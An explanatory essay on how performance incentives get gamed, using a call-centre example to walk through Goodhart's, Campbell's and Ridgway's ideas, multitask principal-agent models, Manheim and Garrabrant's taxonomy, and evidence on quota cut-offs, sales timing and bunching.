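# How fixed performance incentives are gamed, from workplace targets to pay for using or ignoring AI advice

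## What does it mean to game a performance incentive?

A performance incentive is a reward that depends on a recorded measure of someone's work, such as a sales commission or a bonus for hospital managers who cut waiting times. People sometimes find ways to improve their recorded results that do little to improve the work itself. This is usually called gaming, and writers on management, economics and public policy have described it for most of a century. More recently, the same problem has come up with people who take advice from an AI and are paid based on how accurate they are or whether they use the AI at all.

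Take a call centre that pays its staff one pound for every call they close. The manager wants callers to go away with their problems solved. That is the *goal*, the performance the organisation wants, and it is hard to see. A caller whose broadband works on Tuesday may lose it again on Friday, and nobody at the call centre will know unless the caller rings back. The phone system, on the other hand, counts closed calls at no extra cost. So the manager pays for closed calls, and the count becomes the *measure*, the recorded quantity that stands in for the goal. If the manager instead offers twenty pounds to anyone who closes sixty calls in a day, then sixty is a *target*: a level of the measure that earns a reward, or avoids a penalty, when someone reaches it. Economists call the party that sets the reward the *principal* and the party that works under it the *agent*. Here the manager is the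 principal and the person on the phone is the agent. (Call centres also use "agent" as a job title, so "operator" is the safer word for the staff.)

Even a carefully chosen measure can differ from the goal. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (2022) gives two reasons. First, a measure has to be ready before the decision is made, so it leaves out whatever shows up later. Journal editors, for example, would like to know whether a study will replicate before they accept it, but that information does not exist yet. Second, collecting a measure takes time and money, which limits how much information it can hold. *Building less-flawed metrics* (2023) adds that people also choose measures for convenience, though "easy to measure is rarely the same as important". The count of closed calls is easy to collect, but it holds limited information and leaves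 out anything that shows up after the call is closed.

A call-centre operator paid one pound per call can earn more by hanging up on customers. At one bank's call centre in 1999, about 7% of calls earlier in the year lasted less than ten seconds, and the manager discovered that operators were cutting customers off to get extra rest. After a correction that October, the share was about 2%. Those operators wanted rest rather than money, but schemes that put too much weight on short calls or the number of calls often lead to the same behaviour.

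### Gaming and its neighbours

Gaming means raising the measure, or reaching the target, through actions that do not serve the goal in the way the measure assumes. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in the English health service, Bevan and Hood (2006) define it as "reactive subversion", or "hitting the target and missing the point" for short. They also count any fall in performance where no target applies as gaming. Such a fall is better named separately, as *displacement*, because it requires no trick. For example, an operator who stops writing up notes for whichever colleague takes the next call, and uses the time to answer another call, has displaced useful work while still handling every call properly.

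A rising count can also be good news. Suppose an operator learns the billing system well and now settles in five minutes a dispute that used to take eight. The operator closes more calls and earns more, and the callers do not need to ring again. This is the honest improvement the manager hoped to buy. Another operator hears that a caller has two problems, deals with one, and asks the caller to ring back about the other. The count goes up by two instead of one, and the caller has to queue twice. Both operators responded to the money, but only the second gamed the incentive, because the extra closed call did not bring the extra solved problem that the manager took it to stand for.

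Gaming is a response to the reward, so a change in the count that comes from luck is not gaming. If a storm brings down the lines in one district, the operator who covers it may spend the week on long, difficult calls and close half the usual number. If the phone system drops a connection and the caller redials, the log shows two closed calls. This kind of luck can make a scheme unfair, and it can make the scheme expensive to run if staff want compensation for the risk.

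The last practice to distinguish from gaming is fraud, such as when an operator enters calls that never took place. The simplest way to tell them apart is to imagine a perfect audit of the records. It would expose the invented calls but find nothing wrong with the operator who hung up after eight seconds, because the log correctly shows an eight-second call. Some cases fall in between. An operator who dials a friend at the next desk has made a real call, and the log is accurate, yet most managers would call it cheating. Bevan and Hood treat the manipulation of data as a range, from the use of ambiguous definitions to fabrication.

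They also point out that a reported figure shows little by itself. Suppose the figures show that a target was met, but the principal doesn't know how many people under the scheme are inclined to game it. All may be well. The measured work may be good but the unmeasured work unacceptably poor. The measured work may look fine even though what people did ran against the purpose of the target. Or people may have missed the target and hidden the fact. Because the reported figure is the same in all four cases, a manager needs other evidence to tell them apart.

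Nothing in the definition requires intent, and people can game a measure while believing that they are doing the job well.

### Where the idea comes from

Five texts supply most of the vocabulary, and later writers often treat them as interchangeable. They make different claims.

The oldest is V. F. Ridgway's 1956 article "Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements", though it had forerunners. According to *Holding Accountability to Account*, Clarence Ridley and Herbert Simon concluded in 1938 that numbers were mostly unsuited to judging city services, which have several purposes that are hard to define. Ridgway, quoted in Ness Labs' *The fallacy of "what gets measured gets managed"*, calls quantitative measures "undoubtedly useful" tools, but warns that the side effects of using them indiscriminately can outweigh the benefits. The accounting professor James R. Martin summarizes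 his cases. A public employment office judged its interviewers by the number of interviews they held, so they interviewed fast and placed very few applicants in jobs. A law enforcement agency set its investigators a quota of eight cases a month, so towards the end of the month they picked quick, easy cases and left more urgent ones waiting.

Ridgway did not think that adding more measures would necessarily fix this. With several measures, each person has to guess whether a gain on one is worth a loss on another. Combining them into one weighted score removes the guess, but when the US Air Force did this, the results included lower morale and antagonism between crews. Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* reports Ridgway's most quoted point, that people read even a measure introduced purely for information as a statement of what matters in their job. On that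 view, measuring closed calls could cause trouble at the call centre even before it paid anyone for closing them.

In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the psychologist Donald Campbell made two claims about public statistics that are now known as Campbell's law. The more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor. The second claim is the distinctive one. Campbell's example was the clearance rate, the proportion of crimes that the police solve. Officers could raise it by not recording complaints they had little hope of solving, which corrupts the statistic. They could also raise it by offering a captured burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, which corrupts justice as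 well. In the view of the sociologist whose fieldwork Campbell relied on, the burglar had not committed some of these burglaries. Campbell acknowledged that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. He noted Ridgway's doubts about using several imperfect indicators together, but was more hopeful than Ridgway.

Goodhart's Law began as a remark about the money supply by Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer by monetary aggregates (totals such as cash plus bank deposits), and each tended to pick the one with the most stable relationship to national income and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that this fitted "Goodhart's Law", that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once it is put under pressure for purposes of control. In an encyclopedia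 entry that a central banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls being struck that the breakdown was worst for the aggregates the authorities had chosen. He also calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, offers somewhat better support, citing work across several developed economies in which the targeted aggregate behaved differently from the untargeted ones.

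The British case was very different from a bonus scheme. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of the 1975 paper, examines what followed when the authorities changed their approach in 1971. (The reprint's date has misled some readers, such as Bevan and Hood, who trace the law to the failure of money supply targets in the 1980s.) The authorities had justified the change partly by a stable relationship between money, incomes and interest rates, which Goodhart had helped to estimate, but the relationship broke down within a couple of years. He later put much of the blame on the new rules, which encouraged banks to compete so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money again. Nobody was paying the banks to change the money supply. They were doing ordinary business under new rules, and the old statistics no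 longer described their behaviour. Goodhart notes that his law contains the core of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes. He also points out that the authorities who set a target want to report success and may ignore manipulation they see, which writers on gaming tend to forget.

The sentence most people quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart. It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her essay on the audit of British universities, and restates a point by Keith Hoskin, who wrote on the history of accountability. Strathern's example was the upper second-class degree. The more it becomes what everyone expects, the less it distinguishes one student from another, though students may have learned as much as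 ever.

The short version of Goodhart's law is widely repeated and has become vague. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, states that measuring something inherently changes behaviour, which is closer to Ridgway's point than to Goodhart's. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that wider use has perhaps made the term ambiguous, and that Campbell arguably had the idea first. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, usefully distinguish a weak law, where pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong law, where it does harm.

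"On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", a 1975 paper by the management scholar Steven Kerr, collects cases in which an organisation rewards one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. Universities hope for good teaching but promote people for publications. American soldiers in the Second World War went home when the war was won, while those in Vietnam went home when their tour of duty ended, whether or not the war was won. Kerr thought this helped to explain why they fought differently. Among the causes he listed for such mismatches was a fascination with "objective" criteria, which leads managers to reward what they can count.

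Suppose that for years the call centre operators who closed the most calls also had the most satisfied callers. The manager notices and starts to pay per closed call, and the pattern disappears, as Goodhart described. If everyone now closes sixty calls a day, the count no longer shows who is good at the job, which is Strathern's point. If callers have learned that they must ring three times to get anything done, the service itself has got worse, as Campbell feared. Kerr's objection is that the manager wanted problems solved but paid for closed calls. These differences matter because they affect when a manager can spot the problem. Kerr's mismatch can be found by thinking about the scheme before it begins, but the collapse Goodhart described only shows after people have started to respond, so a manager who never looks at the scheme again will miss it.

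### Two senses of "static"

People who complain that an incentive is fixed, or static, may mean that it is *uniform across cases*, so every closed call earns one pound, whether it was about a forgotten password or a disputed bill. Or they may mean that it is *unrevised over time*, as when a manager set the rate five years ago and has not changed it since.

A scheme can be static in only one of these senses. A call centre might pay one pound for a password call and four for a call about a disputed bill, and keep those rates for five years. The reward varies from case to case, but the rule stays the same throughout. Another call centre might pay a flat pound for every call, with a manager who reviews the scheme each quarter. On finding that operators hang up on people, the manager stops paying for calls that last under a minute. The rate is still uniform across the calls that count, but the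 rule has been revised.

The two kinds of rigidity cause problems at different times. A uniform rate rewards choosing easy calls from the start, much as the monthly quota did for Ridgway's investigators. An unrevised rule may work well at first and then get worse as people learn to game it. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes the second problem in scores that rank AI systems by how well they explain their outputs. Researchers validate a score on one group of systems. Developers then build new systems to do well on that score, the original group no longer resembles the systems in use, and the score's validity can "wear off".

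Relaxing one rule of an incentive scheme can create a new problem. Bevan and Hood give examples from Soviet planning. If every factory has the same target, the better ones can let their performance fall to that level. If planners instead base each factory's next target on its last result, managers have a reason not to do too well this year.

The word "dynamic" has the same ambiguity. Experimenters who study AI advice have used it for a bonus whose size varies from case to case by a rule they announce in advance. "Case-dependent" is more exact, because the rule doesn't change during the experiment. Results from such a bonus are evidence about uniform rewards, but they don't show what happens when a principal revises a scheme after people have learned to game it.

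## Why does paying for a measure pull effort away from the goal?

For some years after Kerr's paper, economists had no model in which an organisation could reward one thing while hoping for another. Gibbons (2001) admits in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* that the classic model of incentive pay "cannot even express Kerr's title". That model has one agent, one kind of effort and one output. The principal sees the output, which depends partly on effort and partly on luck, and pays the agent a share of it. A bigger share makes the agent work harder, but it also ties the agent's income more closely to luck, and cautious people want extra pay for bearing that risk. The best share balances the two effects. The agent can't game this scheme, because the output is by definition everything the principal cares about.

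Economists model this problem by splitting effort into parts and letting the measure differ from the goal. The best-known model is in Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), and George Baker developed another in papers from 1992 and 2002. Gibbons's survey *Incentives in Organizations* (1998) describes these as models in which firms "get what they pay for". His 2001 draft supplies the algebra that the survey omits.

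### Paying for the wrong work

Go back to the call centre that pays for each closed call. Let a₁ be the effort an operator puts into solving callers' problems. Let a₂ be the effort that goes into a trick for raising the count, such as asking callers with two problems to ring back about the second. The value to the call centre is

V = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂

and the number of closed calls is

P = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂.

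Here f₁ and f₂ are the value that one unit of each kind of effort creates, and g₁ and g₂ are how much that unit adds to the count of closed calls. The operator earns s + bP, a salary of s plus a bonus of b for each closed call. Effort costs the operator (a₁² + a₂²)/2, a money figure for how tiring it is. Because the terms are squared, each further unit of effort is more tiring than the one before. Luck also affects V and P, but Gibbons assumes the operator doesn't mind risk, so luck drops out of the calculation.

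One more unit of problem-solving adds g₁ to the count, and so b·g₁ to the operator's pay. With this cost function, the extra unit costs a₁, the amount of problem-solving the operator is already doing. The operator keeps adding effort until the gain and the cost are equal, so a₁ = b·g₁, and by the same reasoning a₂ = b·g₂. Neither f₁ nor f₂ appears in these equations, so operators in this model put their effort where it raises the count, regardless of its effect on the caller.

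The manager has to choose b knowing this. The bonus only moves money from the call centre to the operator, so what the two sides gain between them is the value minus the cost of the effort. Putting in the operator's choices gives

b(f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) − b²(g₁² + g₂²)/2

which peaks at

b* = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂)/(g₁² + g₂²), or (f·g)/|g|² in vector notation.

We can draw f = (f₁, f₂) and g = (g₁, g₂) as two arrows from the same point. The formula then becomes b* = (|f|/|g|) cos θ, where |f| and |g| are the lengths of the arrows and θ is the angle between them. The lengths depend partly on units. If the phone system logged every call as ten calls, the manager could divide the bonus by ten and nothing else would change. A difference in angle is harder to correct. When the arrows point the same way, paying for the count works as well as paying for the value itself. When they are at right angles, cos θ is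 zero, so the best bonus is zero. In between, a little more algebra shows that the best bonus delivers a fraction cos²θ of what the manager could get by paying for value directly.

Suppose a unit of real work creates one unit of value and adds one to the count (f = 1, g = 1), while a unit of gaming creates no value and adds two to the count (f = 0, g = 2). The best rate is then (1×1 + 0×2)/(1² + 2²) = 0.2.

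| Bonus rate b | Real work | Gaming | Count P | Value V | Cost of effort | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

At bonus rates above 0.4, the call centre and the operator would together do better with no bonus. At a rate of 1 with no salary, the call centre pays 5 for work worth 1, so it loses 4. The operator spends 2.5 on effort and comes out 2.5 ahead, leaving a combined loss of 1.5.

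A badly chosen measure can do serious harm without pulling any effort away from the goal. In this example, real work rises in step with the bonus, and at b = 1 it reaches the level a manager would choose if they could see it and pay for it directly. Someone who checked only the quality of the service would think the scheme a success. The loss is all wasted effort, because 2 of the 2.5 units of cost at that rate go on asking people to ring back.

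The result is worse if gaming does harm. Suppose each unit of gaming destroys half a unit of value, because callers have to queue twice. Then f·g = 1 − 1 = 0, and the best bonus is zero. Gibbons describes a case that looks at least this bad. Sears paid mechanics in its car-repair shops based on the profit from repairs that customers authorised, and mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs. Sears abolished the plan in 1992, when California officials were preparing to close the shops across the state.

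The same algebra applies when the reward is the same for every case and no trick is involved. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that the two "actions" can be the same kind of effort in two situations that only the agent can tell apart, which is how Baker set up his model. Suppose each unit of effort is worth 3 on disputed bills and 1 on forgotten passwords, and adds one to the count in either case. The best single rate is 2, which gives a net gain of 4 but leads the operator to put too little effort into bills and too much into passwords. If the phone system recorded the type of call, the manager could pay 3 for bills and 1 for passwords, for a net gain of 5.

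### Noise and distortion

A measure can also be bad because it is noisy, meaning that luck affects it. Noise makes strong incentives expensive, but it doesn't pull effort towards the wrong task. In the classic model, the agent's optimal share of output is 1/(1 + rσ²c″), where r is how much the agent dislikes risk, σ² is the variance of the luck, and c″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more tiring. With c″ = 1 and rσ² = 1, the agent should get half of each extra pound of output. An agent who doesn't mind risk should get all of it, however noisy the output is.

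Suppose the call centre rings ten random callers a week later to ask whether their problem is still fixed, and bases the operator's pay on the answers. With so few callers, an operator could score very badly one week through bad luck. But the main way to improve the score is to fix problems, at least while the operator can't tell who will be surveyed. The count of closed calls is exact but badly distorted, because operators can raise it without fixing problems. Collecting a year of data would average out most of the luck in the survey scores but wouldn't correct the distortion in the call count.

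This is why it can be a mistake to pick a measure because it correlates well with the goal. Gibbons, who credits Baker with clarifying this point, gives the example of a division's accounting earnings and the whole firm's share price. The two might move together closely because booms and recessions affect both. But earnings reflect only what managers do in the short run, so managers paid on earnings have a reason to neglect the long run, however strong the correlation. Gibbons writes that "Alignment is more important than noise", meaning that the actions a measure encourages matter more than how closely it tracks the goal.

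If employers limit incentive pay mainly because of noise, bonuses should be weaker where luck matters more. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) describes this as the standard test of the classic theory, and one that empirical research had not clearly confirmed. This counts against noise as the explanation but doesn't show that distortion is the right one. The size of a bonus can't settle the question either. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that if agents can waste resources on manipulating the measure, the best bonus can be exactly the same as in a model with honest agents and random error.

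### When tasks compete for the same hours

The cost function in the worked example adds up the two efforts separately, so putting more effort into one does not make the other any harder for the operator. Gibbons notes that this rules out the potentially important case where the actions compete for the agent's attention. Displacement happens because an operator has only so many hours in a shift.

Holmstrom and Milgrom start from the dispute over paying American teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. The critics preferred a fixed wage. Older models of incentive pay couldn't represent their argument because they included only one task.

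Suppose the principal can measure basic skills (task 1) and can't measure higher-order thinking at all (task 2). Teachers do some of both without a bonus, because they don't find all work unpleasant. Let B₁ and B₂ be the value of a little more attention to each task. If teachers don't mind risk, the best bonus for basic skills is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂).

The C terms come from the teacher's cost of effort. C₁₂ is how much harder task 2 gets when the teacher does more of task 1, and C₂₂ is how much harder it gets when the teacher does more of task 2 itself. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of task 2 that a teacher drops for each extra unit of task 1. So the principal should pay what the measured work is worth, minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If a unit of drilling and a unit of thinking are each worth 1, the right bonus is 0.5 when an extra unit of drilling displaces half a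 unit of thinking, and zero when it displaces a full unit. When doing one task makes the other easier, the ratio is negative and the bonus should be larger than the measured work is worth.

The effect is most extreme when tasks are perfect substitutes, meaning that the worker cares only about total hours. Suppose an operator will work eight hours for a flat salary and doesn't mind how the time is split between answering calls and writing up notes for colleagues. The value of the service is the hours on calls multiplied by the hours on notes, so calls without notes are worthless. The manager asks for four hours of each and gets a value of 4 × 4 = 16. If the manager adds a small bonus per call, the operator earns more by spending all the time on calls, so the notes stop. Even if the operator works a ninth hour, the value falls to 9 × 0 = 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in cases like this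 the best linear scheme is flat pay with no bonus, even if the worker doesn't mind risk and the manager can measure work on calls perfectly.

The proof works only if people do a decent amount of work for a flat wage and the unmeasured task is essential. If operators sat idle without a bonus, flat pay would get the manager nothing. Real operators probably also care a bit about their notes, so a bonus of a penny a call would not make them stop writing notes altogether. The formula with the ratio is the better guide for ordinary cases, where the theory supports a weaker bonus more often than none.

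Holmstrom and Milgrom offer some evidence from how firms pay people, though they fit their model to known facts rather than testing it on new ones. Home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and miserable for the owner. Commercial building contracts often do include one, which they explain by saying that commercial buyers can specify and check quality, so they can safely reward speed. They acknowledge that homeowners may also skip the bonus because they keep changing the design, which would void the clause. Studies of the electronic components industry found that the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales force or used independent representatives was how hard it was to measure each person's sales. In fast food, franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while managers of near-identical company-owned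 restaurants typically get no explicit bonus on sales or profit. The franchisee owns the restaurant's long-term value and so has a reason to look after it, whereas a salaried manager with a strong sales bonus might let it run down.

A principal who can't pay for a task can still encourage it by making the alternatives less attractive, for example by weakening the bonus on a competing task or banning distractions. Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore expect an office worker on a fixed wage to face stricter rules about personal business than a salesperson on commission. On this view, much bureaucracy is a sensible response to work that is hard to measure. They also suggest splitting jobs, so that one person does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and someone else does the rest under weaker ones. That could work for calls and notes, but not for the speed and quality of a single call,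 because the same operator has to provide both at once. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes his career as a move from models narrowly about pay to a broader view in which firms make heavy use of instruments other than money.

Putting a bigger bonus on the neglected task can backfire, because if the principal measures that task badly, a stronger reward for it brings more gaming (*Misaligned Agents*, 2026). That paper suggests choosing a different kind of manager instead. *The Value of Non-Value Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) considers a company that wants both profit, which it can measure well, and social impact, which it can't. The paper shows that the company may do best to appoint someone who cares more about impact than the investors do. The company can then pay strongly for profit, and the manager's own bias stops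 impact from suffering. At the call centre, this would mean hiring operators who can't stand leaving a problem half-solved, and then paying them per call. The result is theoretical and depends on being able to recognise such people at the interview.

### Four versions of Goodhart's law

In all of these models, someone responds to a reward. A measure can also stop tracking the goal when nobody is responding to one, and people call that Goodhart's law too. Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Their categories were partly meant for AI systems that optimise a fixed proxy, but they also apply well enough to workplaces such as call centres.

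The *regressional* version also comes from noise, this time in selection. Suppose a manager promotes the operator who closed the most calls last month. That operator is probably good and was probably also lucky. If the average is 40 calls a day, the winner closed 60, and skill and luck vary equally and follow bell curves, the best guess at the winner's usual level is 50. The manager will be disappointed, but the promotion was still the right choice on the available evidence. This is not gaming, because the operator did nothing wrong. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the Garrabrant blog post that introduced the scheme, calls this version the most benign of the four and the hardest to avoid, since it occurs whenever the measure is imperfect.

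In the *extremal* version, the measure reaches values where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Suppose that among operators who close between 30 and 50 calls a day, the faster ones know the systems better and have happier callers. The manager assumes this pattern continues at higher speeds and recruits someone from another company who closes 120. Nobody can diagnose a broadband fault in four minutes, so a count that high no longer reflects knowledge of the systems. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that it is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because behaviour changes sharply. Again, this can happen without gaming, since the recruit may have worked that way for years under a boss who wanted it.

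El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that whether pushing a measure too far is useless or harmful depends on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are. If they are extremely rare, high scores remain reasonably informative. If they are more common (a "long tail"), the highest score is more likely to come from a huge error than from outstanding work, and pushing harder can make things worse.

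The *causal* version starts with an action by the principal. The manager sees in the logs that short calls go with satisfied callers, and sets the phone system to end every call at five minutes. Calls get shorter, but callers get angrier. Easy problems had produced both the short calls and the satisfaction, and the cut-off didn't make the problems easier. The operators haven't gamed anything here either. *Goodhart Taxonomy* tests for this version by checking whether the failure goes away when you only select cases and don't interfere with them. A manager who picked out the naturally short calls from the old logs would still find happy callers.

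In the remaining version, the *adversarial* one, somebody with different aims acts on the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it in two. Sometimes the other party already has its own aim and exploits the principal's measure. For example, a staffing agency that knows the call centre hires on typing speed might coach its applicants only in typing. In other cases, the principal's own reward creates the motive. They call these cobra effects, after the story (possibly untrue) that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones. The operator who asks callers to ring back is an example. In their model, the agent moves the measure through something that was constant or invisible when the principal first studied it. Before the bonus, nobody had any reason to split one call into two, so the manager could not have learned about the tactic from the old logs.

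Only the adversarial version is gaming, and it can work through any of the others. An operator who rushes through 120 calls a day for the bonus is deliberately using the extremal version. This overlap is one reason to be careful with the scheme. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category, and that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. Both objections seem fair. *Goodhart Taxonomy* names the adversarial mechanism as the main one behind the original law, but the British banks' response to the new rules in the early 1970s looks at least as much like the causal version.

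Whether a case is causal or adversarial also depends on whom one treats as the principal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher changes pupils' test scores. If the teacher uses the scores to judge learning, the change only spoils a useful measure, but if a school district uses them to judge the teacher, the same act is adversarial, and a perfect audit would show it to be fraud. The manager who cut calls off at five minutes was a principal making a mistake. But if head office pays that manager a bonus for short calls, the manager is also an agent and may have set the limit to earn the bonus.

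## What does a cut-off add to the problem?

A scheme that pays a pound per closed call pays the same for the fortieth call of the day as for the sixtieth. Many employers instead pay a lump sum for reaching a set level. *Effort or timing* (Steenburgh, 2008) cites a survey in which 72% of firms put lump-sum bonuses in their sales contracts and 58% used commission rates. A cut-off like this can cause problems even when the firm measures exactly what it wants, because the reward for one more sale depends on how many the seller has already made.

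### £500 for 100 sales

Suppose a firm pays its salespeople a salary, plus £500 in any month when they make at least 100 sales. By the last week of the month the easy customers have already bought, and each further sale takes so much effort that a salesperson wouldn't bother for less than £30.

| Sales so far | Sales needed | Cost of reaching 100 | Bonus minus cost | What the seller does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
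| 60 | 40 | £1,200 | −£700 | Gives up |
| 83 | 17 | £510 | −£10 | Gives up |
| 84 | 16 | £480 | £20 | Makes 16 more sales |
| 99 | 1 | £30 | £470 | Makes one more sale |
| 100 | 0 | £0 | £500 | Stops |

A single sale separates the person who works hardest that week from someone who does nothing. In practice the difference is less sharp, because sellers can't be sure how many customers will say yes. Still, if each sale brings the firm £50 of profit before any bonus, the firm would gain from all five people carrying on, and only two do. The same applies to any quota, including one of 200 queries to an AI tool, where the 201st query earns nothing.

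With a steady commission, the number of sales people have already made doesn't affect whether they keep selling. At £35 a sale everyone in the table continues, and at £25 everyone stops. But £35 on each of 100 sales comes to £3,500, so the firm would have to cut salaries to afford it. The £500 bonus is cheaper because it concentrates the money on the last few sales. For someone 16 sales short, it works out at £31.25 a sale, just enough to be worth the effort. A cut-off can therefore be good value if the firm knows roughly how many sales its staff will have made by the last week.

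### Moving sales between months

Now suppose sellers can offer a £40 discount, which the firm pays for, to persuade a customer who would have bought in February to sign in January. Arranging each discount costs the seller £5 of effort. The seller who is 17 short no longer gives up, because bringing 17 sales forward costs £85 of effort and earns the £500 bonus. The firm pays the bonus and £680 in discounts, and sells nothing extra over the two months.

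Discounts can also stop people from making the honest push. Take a seller who reaches 84 each month before the last week. By working for the other 16 both times, this seller makes 200 sales, earns two bonuses and comes out £40 ahead after £960 of effort. Bringing 16 sales forward into January costs only £80. February then stands at 68, too far from the line to be worth chasing, and the seller ends up £420 ahead. The firm gets 168 sales instead of 200 and pays £640 in discounts. (This leaves out the option of borrowing from March in turn.)

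Someone who has already reached 100 has the opposite incentive, and may ask a customer who is ready to sign to wait until the first of the month. Under a steady commission neither move makes sense, because a sale pays the same in either month.

*Paying People to Lie* (Jensen, 2003) describes managers at a heavy equipment maker who shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands to book the sales in time for their bonuses. They then finished assembling the machines, at great expense, in a warehouse near the customer.

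The best estimate of what such behaviour costs comes from enterprise software, the large business systems that can take years to sell. The commission rate there usually climbs as a salesperson's total for the period grows, rather than depending on a single cut-off. Suppose the rate is 5% on the first £1 million of sales in a quarter and 15% on anything above that. Two £1 million deals earn £100,000 in commission if they are signed in separate quarters and £200,000 if they are signed in the same one. If the salesperson has to discount the second deal by 20% to get it signed early, the commission is still £170,000. The firm has then given up £200,000 of revenue and pays £70,000 more in commission.

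Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a leading vendor with a scheme of this kind. According to Kwak (2014), in *The Cost of Comp Plans*, the data covered nearly 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years, with an average deal of about $350,000 and an average discount of over 30%. About three-quarters of sales closed on the last day of a quarter. Larkin calculated how much more or less the salesperson would have earned by closing each deal a quarter earlier or later, then compared prices. Salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when closing the deal paid them more. The mispricing cost the vendor 6% to 8% of revenue.

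One reader with 25 years in the industry replied to Kwak that the main cause of such discounts is executives chasing quarterly figures, since a salesperson can rarely give 30% off without approval. That may well explain why discounts are common at the end of a quarter, but it doesn't explain Larkin's finding that they follow the individual salesperson's commission position. The 6% to 8% covers only the scheme's cost. Kwak points out that the scheme could still be worth having if it makes people work hard enough, or if it attracts overconfident salespeople who work harder than their real chances justify.

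### Cases near the line

Some schemes apply the cut-off to each case separately and score the agent by the number of cases that meet it. Schools are often judged this way. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and ten hours of extra help raises any pupil's score by five marks. If the school's reward depends on its average score, it gains the same amount whichever pupil gets the help. If the reward depends on the number of passes, the school gains from helping a pupil on 57 but not from helping one on 30 or 80.

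Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, looked for this pattern in Chicago's public schools. The city introduced its own accountability rules in 1996. The federal No Child Left Behind Act followed in 2002 and judged schools by the share of pupils who reached a "proficient" score. After each reform, reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range but not among those who had started furthest behind.

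The proficiency standard was tougher in some grades and years than in others, and Neal and Schanzenbach conclude that teachers shifted their attention towards the pupils near the current standard. The weakest pupils may be the hardest to help, so any reform might have missed them, but it is hard to explain the shift by difficulty alone. The result does not show that the weakest pupils learned less than before. They missed out on a gain, which is a milder harm than displacement, and the pupils in the middle got higher scores.

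A cut-off can also influence how managers treat their staff. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior*, used pay records from 244 firms to study sales managers who had their own quotas. A manager just short of a quota has a personal reason to keep a poor performer and lower that person's quota, even if this isn't best for the firm. Benson estimates that this motive explains 13% to 15% of the decisions to retain poor performers or adjust their quotas.

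### What a spike can show

Cut-offs leave a pattern in the results that researchers can look for. Suppose the firm with the £500 bonus has ten sellers at each sales total from 80 to 110 going into the last week. Without a bonus, they would all stop there, and a chart of the final figures would be flat. With the bonus, the 160 people between 84 and 99 all finish on exactly 100. Together with the ten already there, they form a spike of 170 people at 100, and the chart is empty from 84 to 99.

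Economists call this *bunching*. To measure it, they estimate what the figures would have looked like without the cut-off, often by fitting a smooth curve to the counts well away from it. They then compare the spike and the gap with that curve. Bunching is good evidence of a response to the target, because chance alone is unlikely to produce far more results at 100 than at 99. Waiting times in emergency departments with a four-hour target can show the same pattern.

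The spike doesn't show how people reached the cut-off. The 160 sellers needed 1,360 sales between them. If they worked for those sales, the firm has 1,360 more than it would have had. If they brought them forward from next month, the firm has gained no sales overall. If they made them up, the firm has gained no sales and its accounts are false.

Later records can help to separate these cases, because sales borrowed from the next month lower that month's total, and invented sales tend to be cancelled. At the Korean unit of the speech software company Lernout & Hauspie, whose managers earned large bonuses for meeting quarterly targets, 90% of one quarter's revenue came from 30 deals signed in its final nine days. The unit later had to cancel 21 of them, according to a newspaper report that Jensen quotes.

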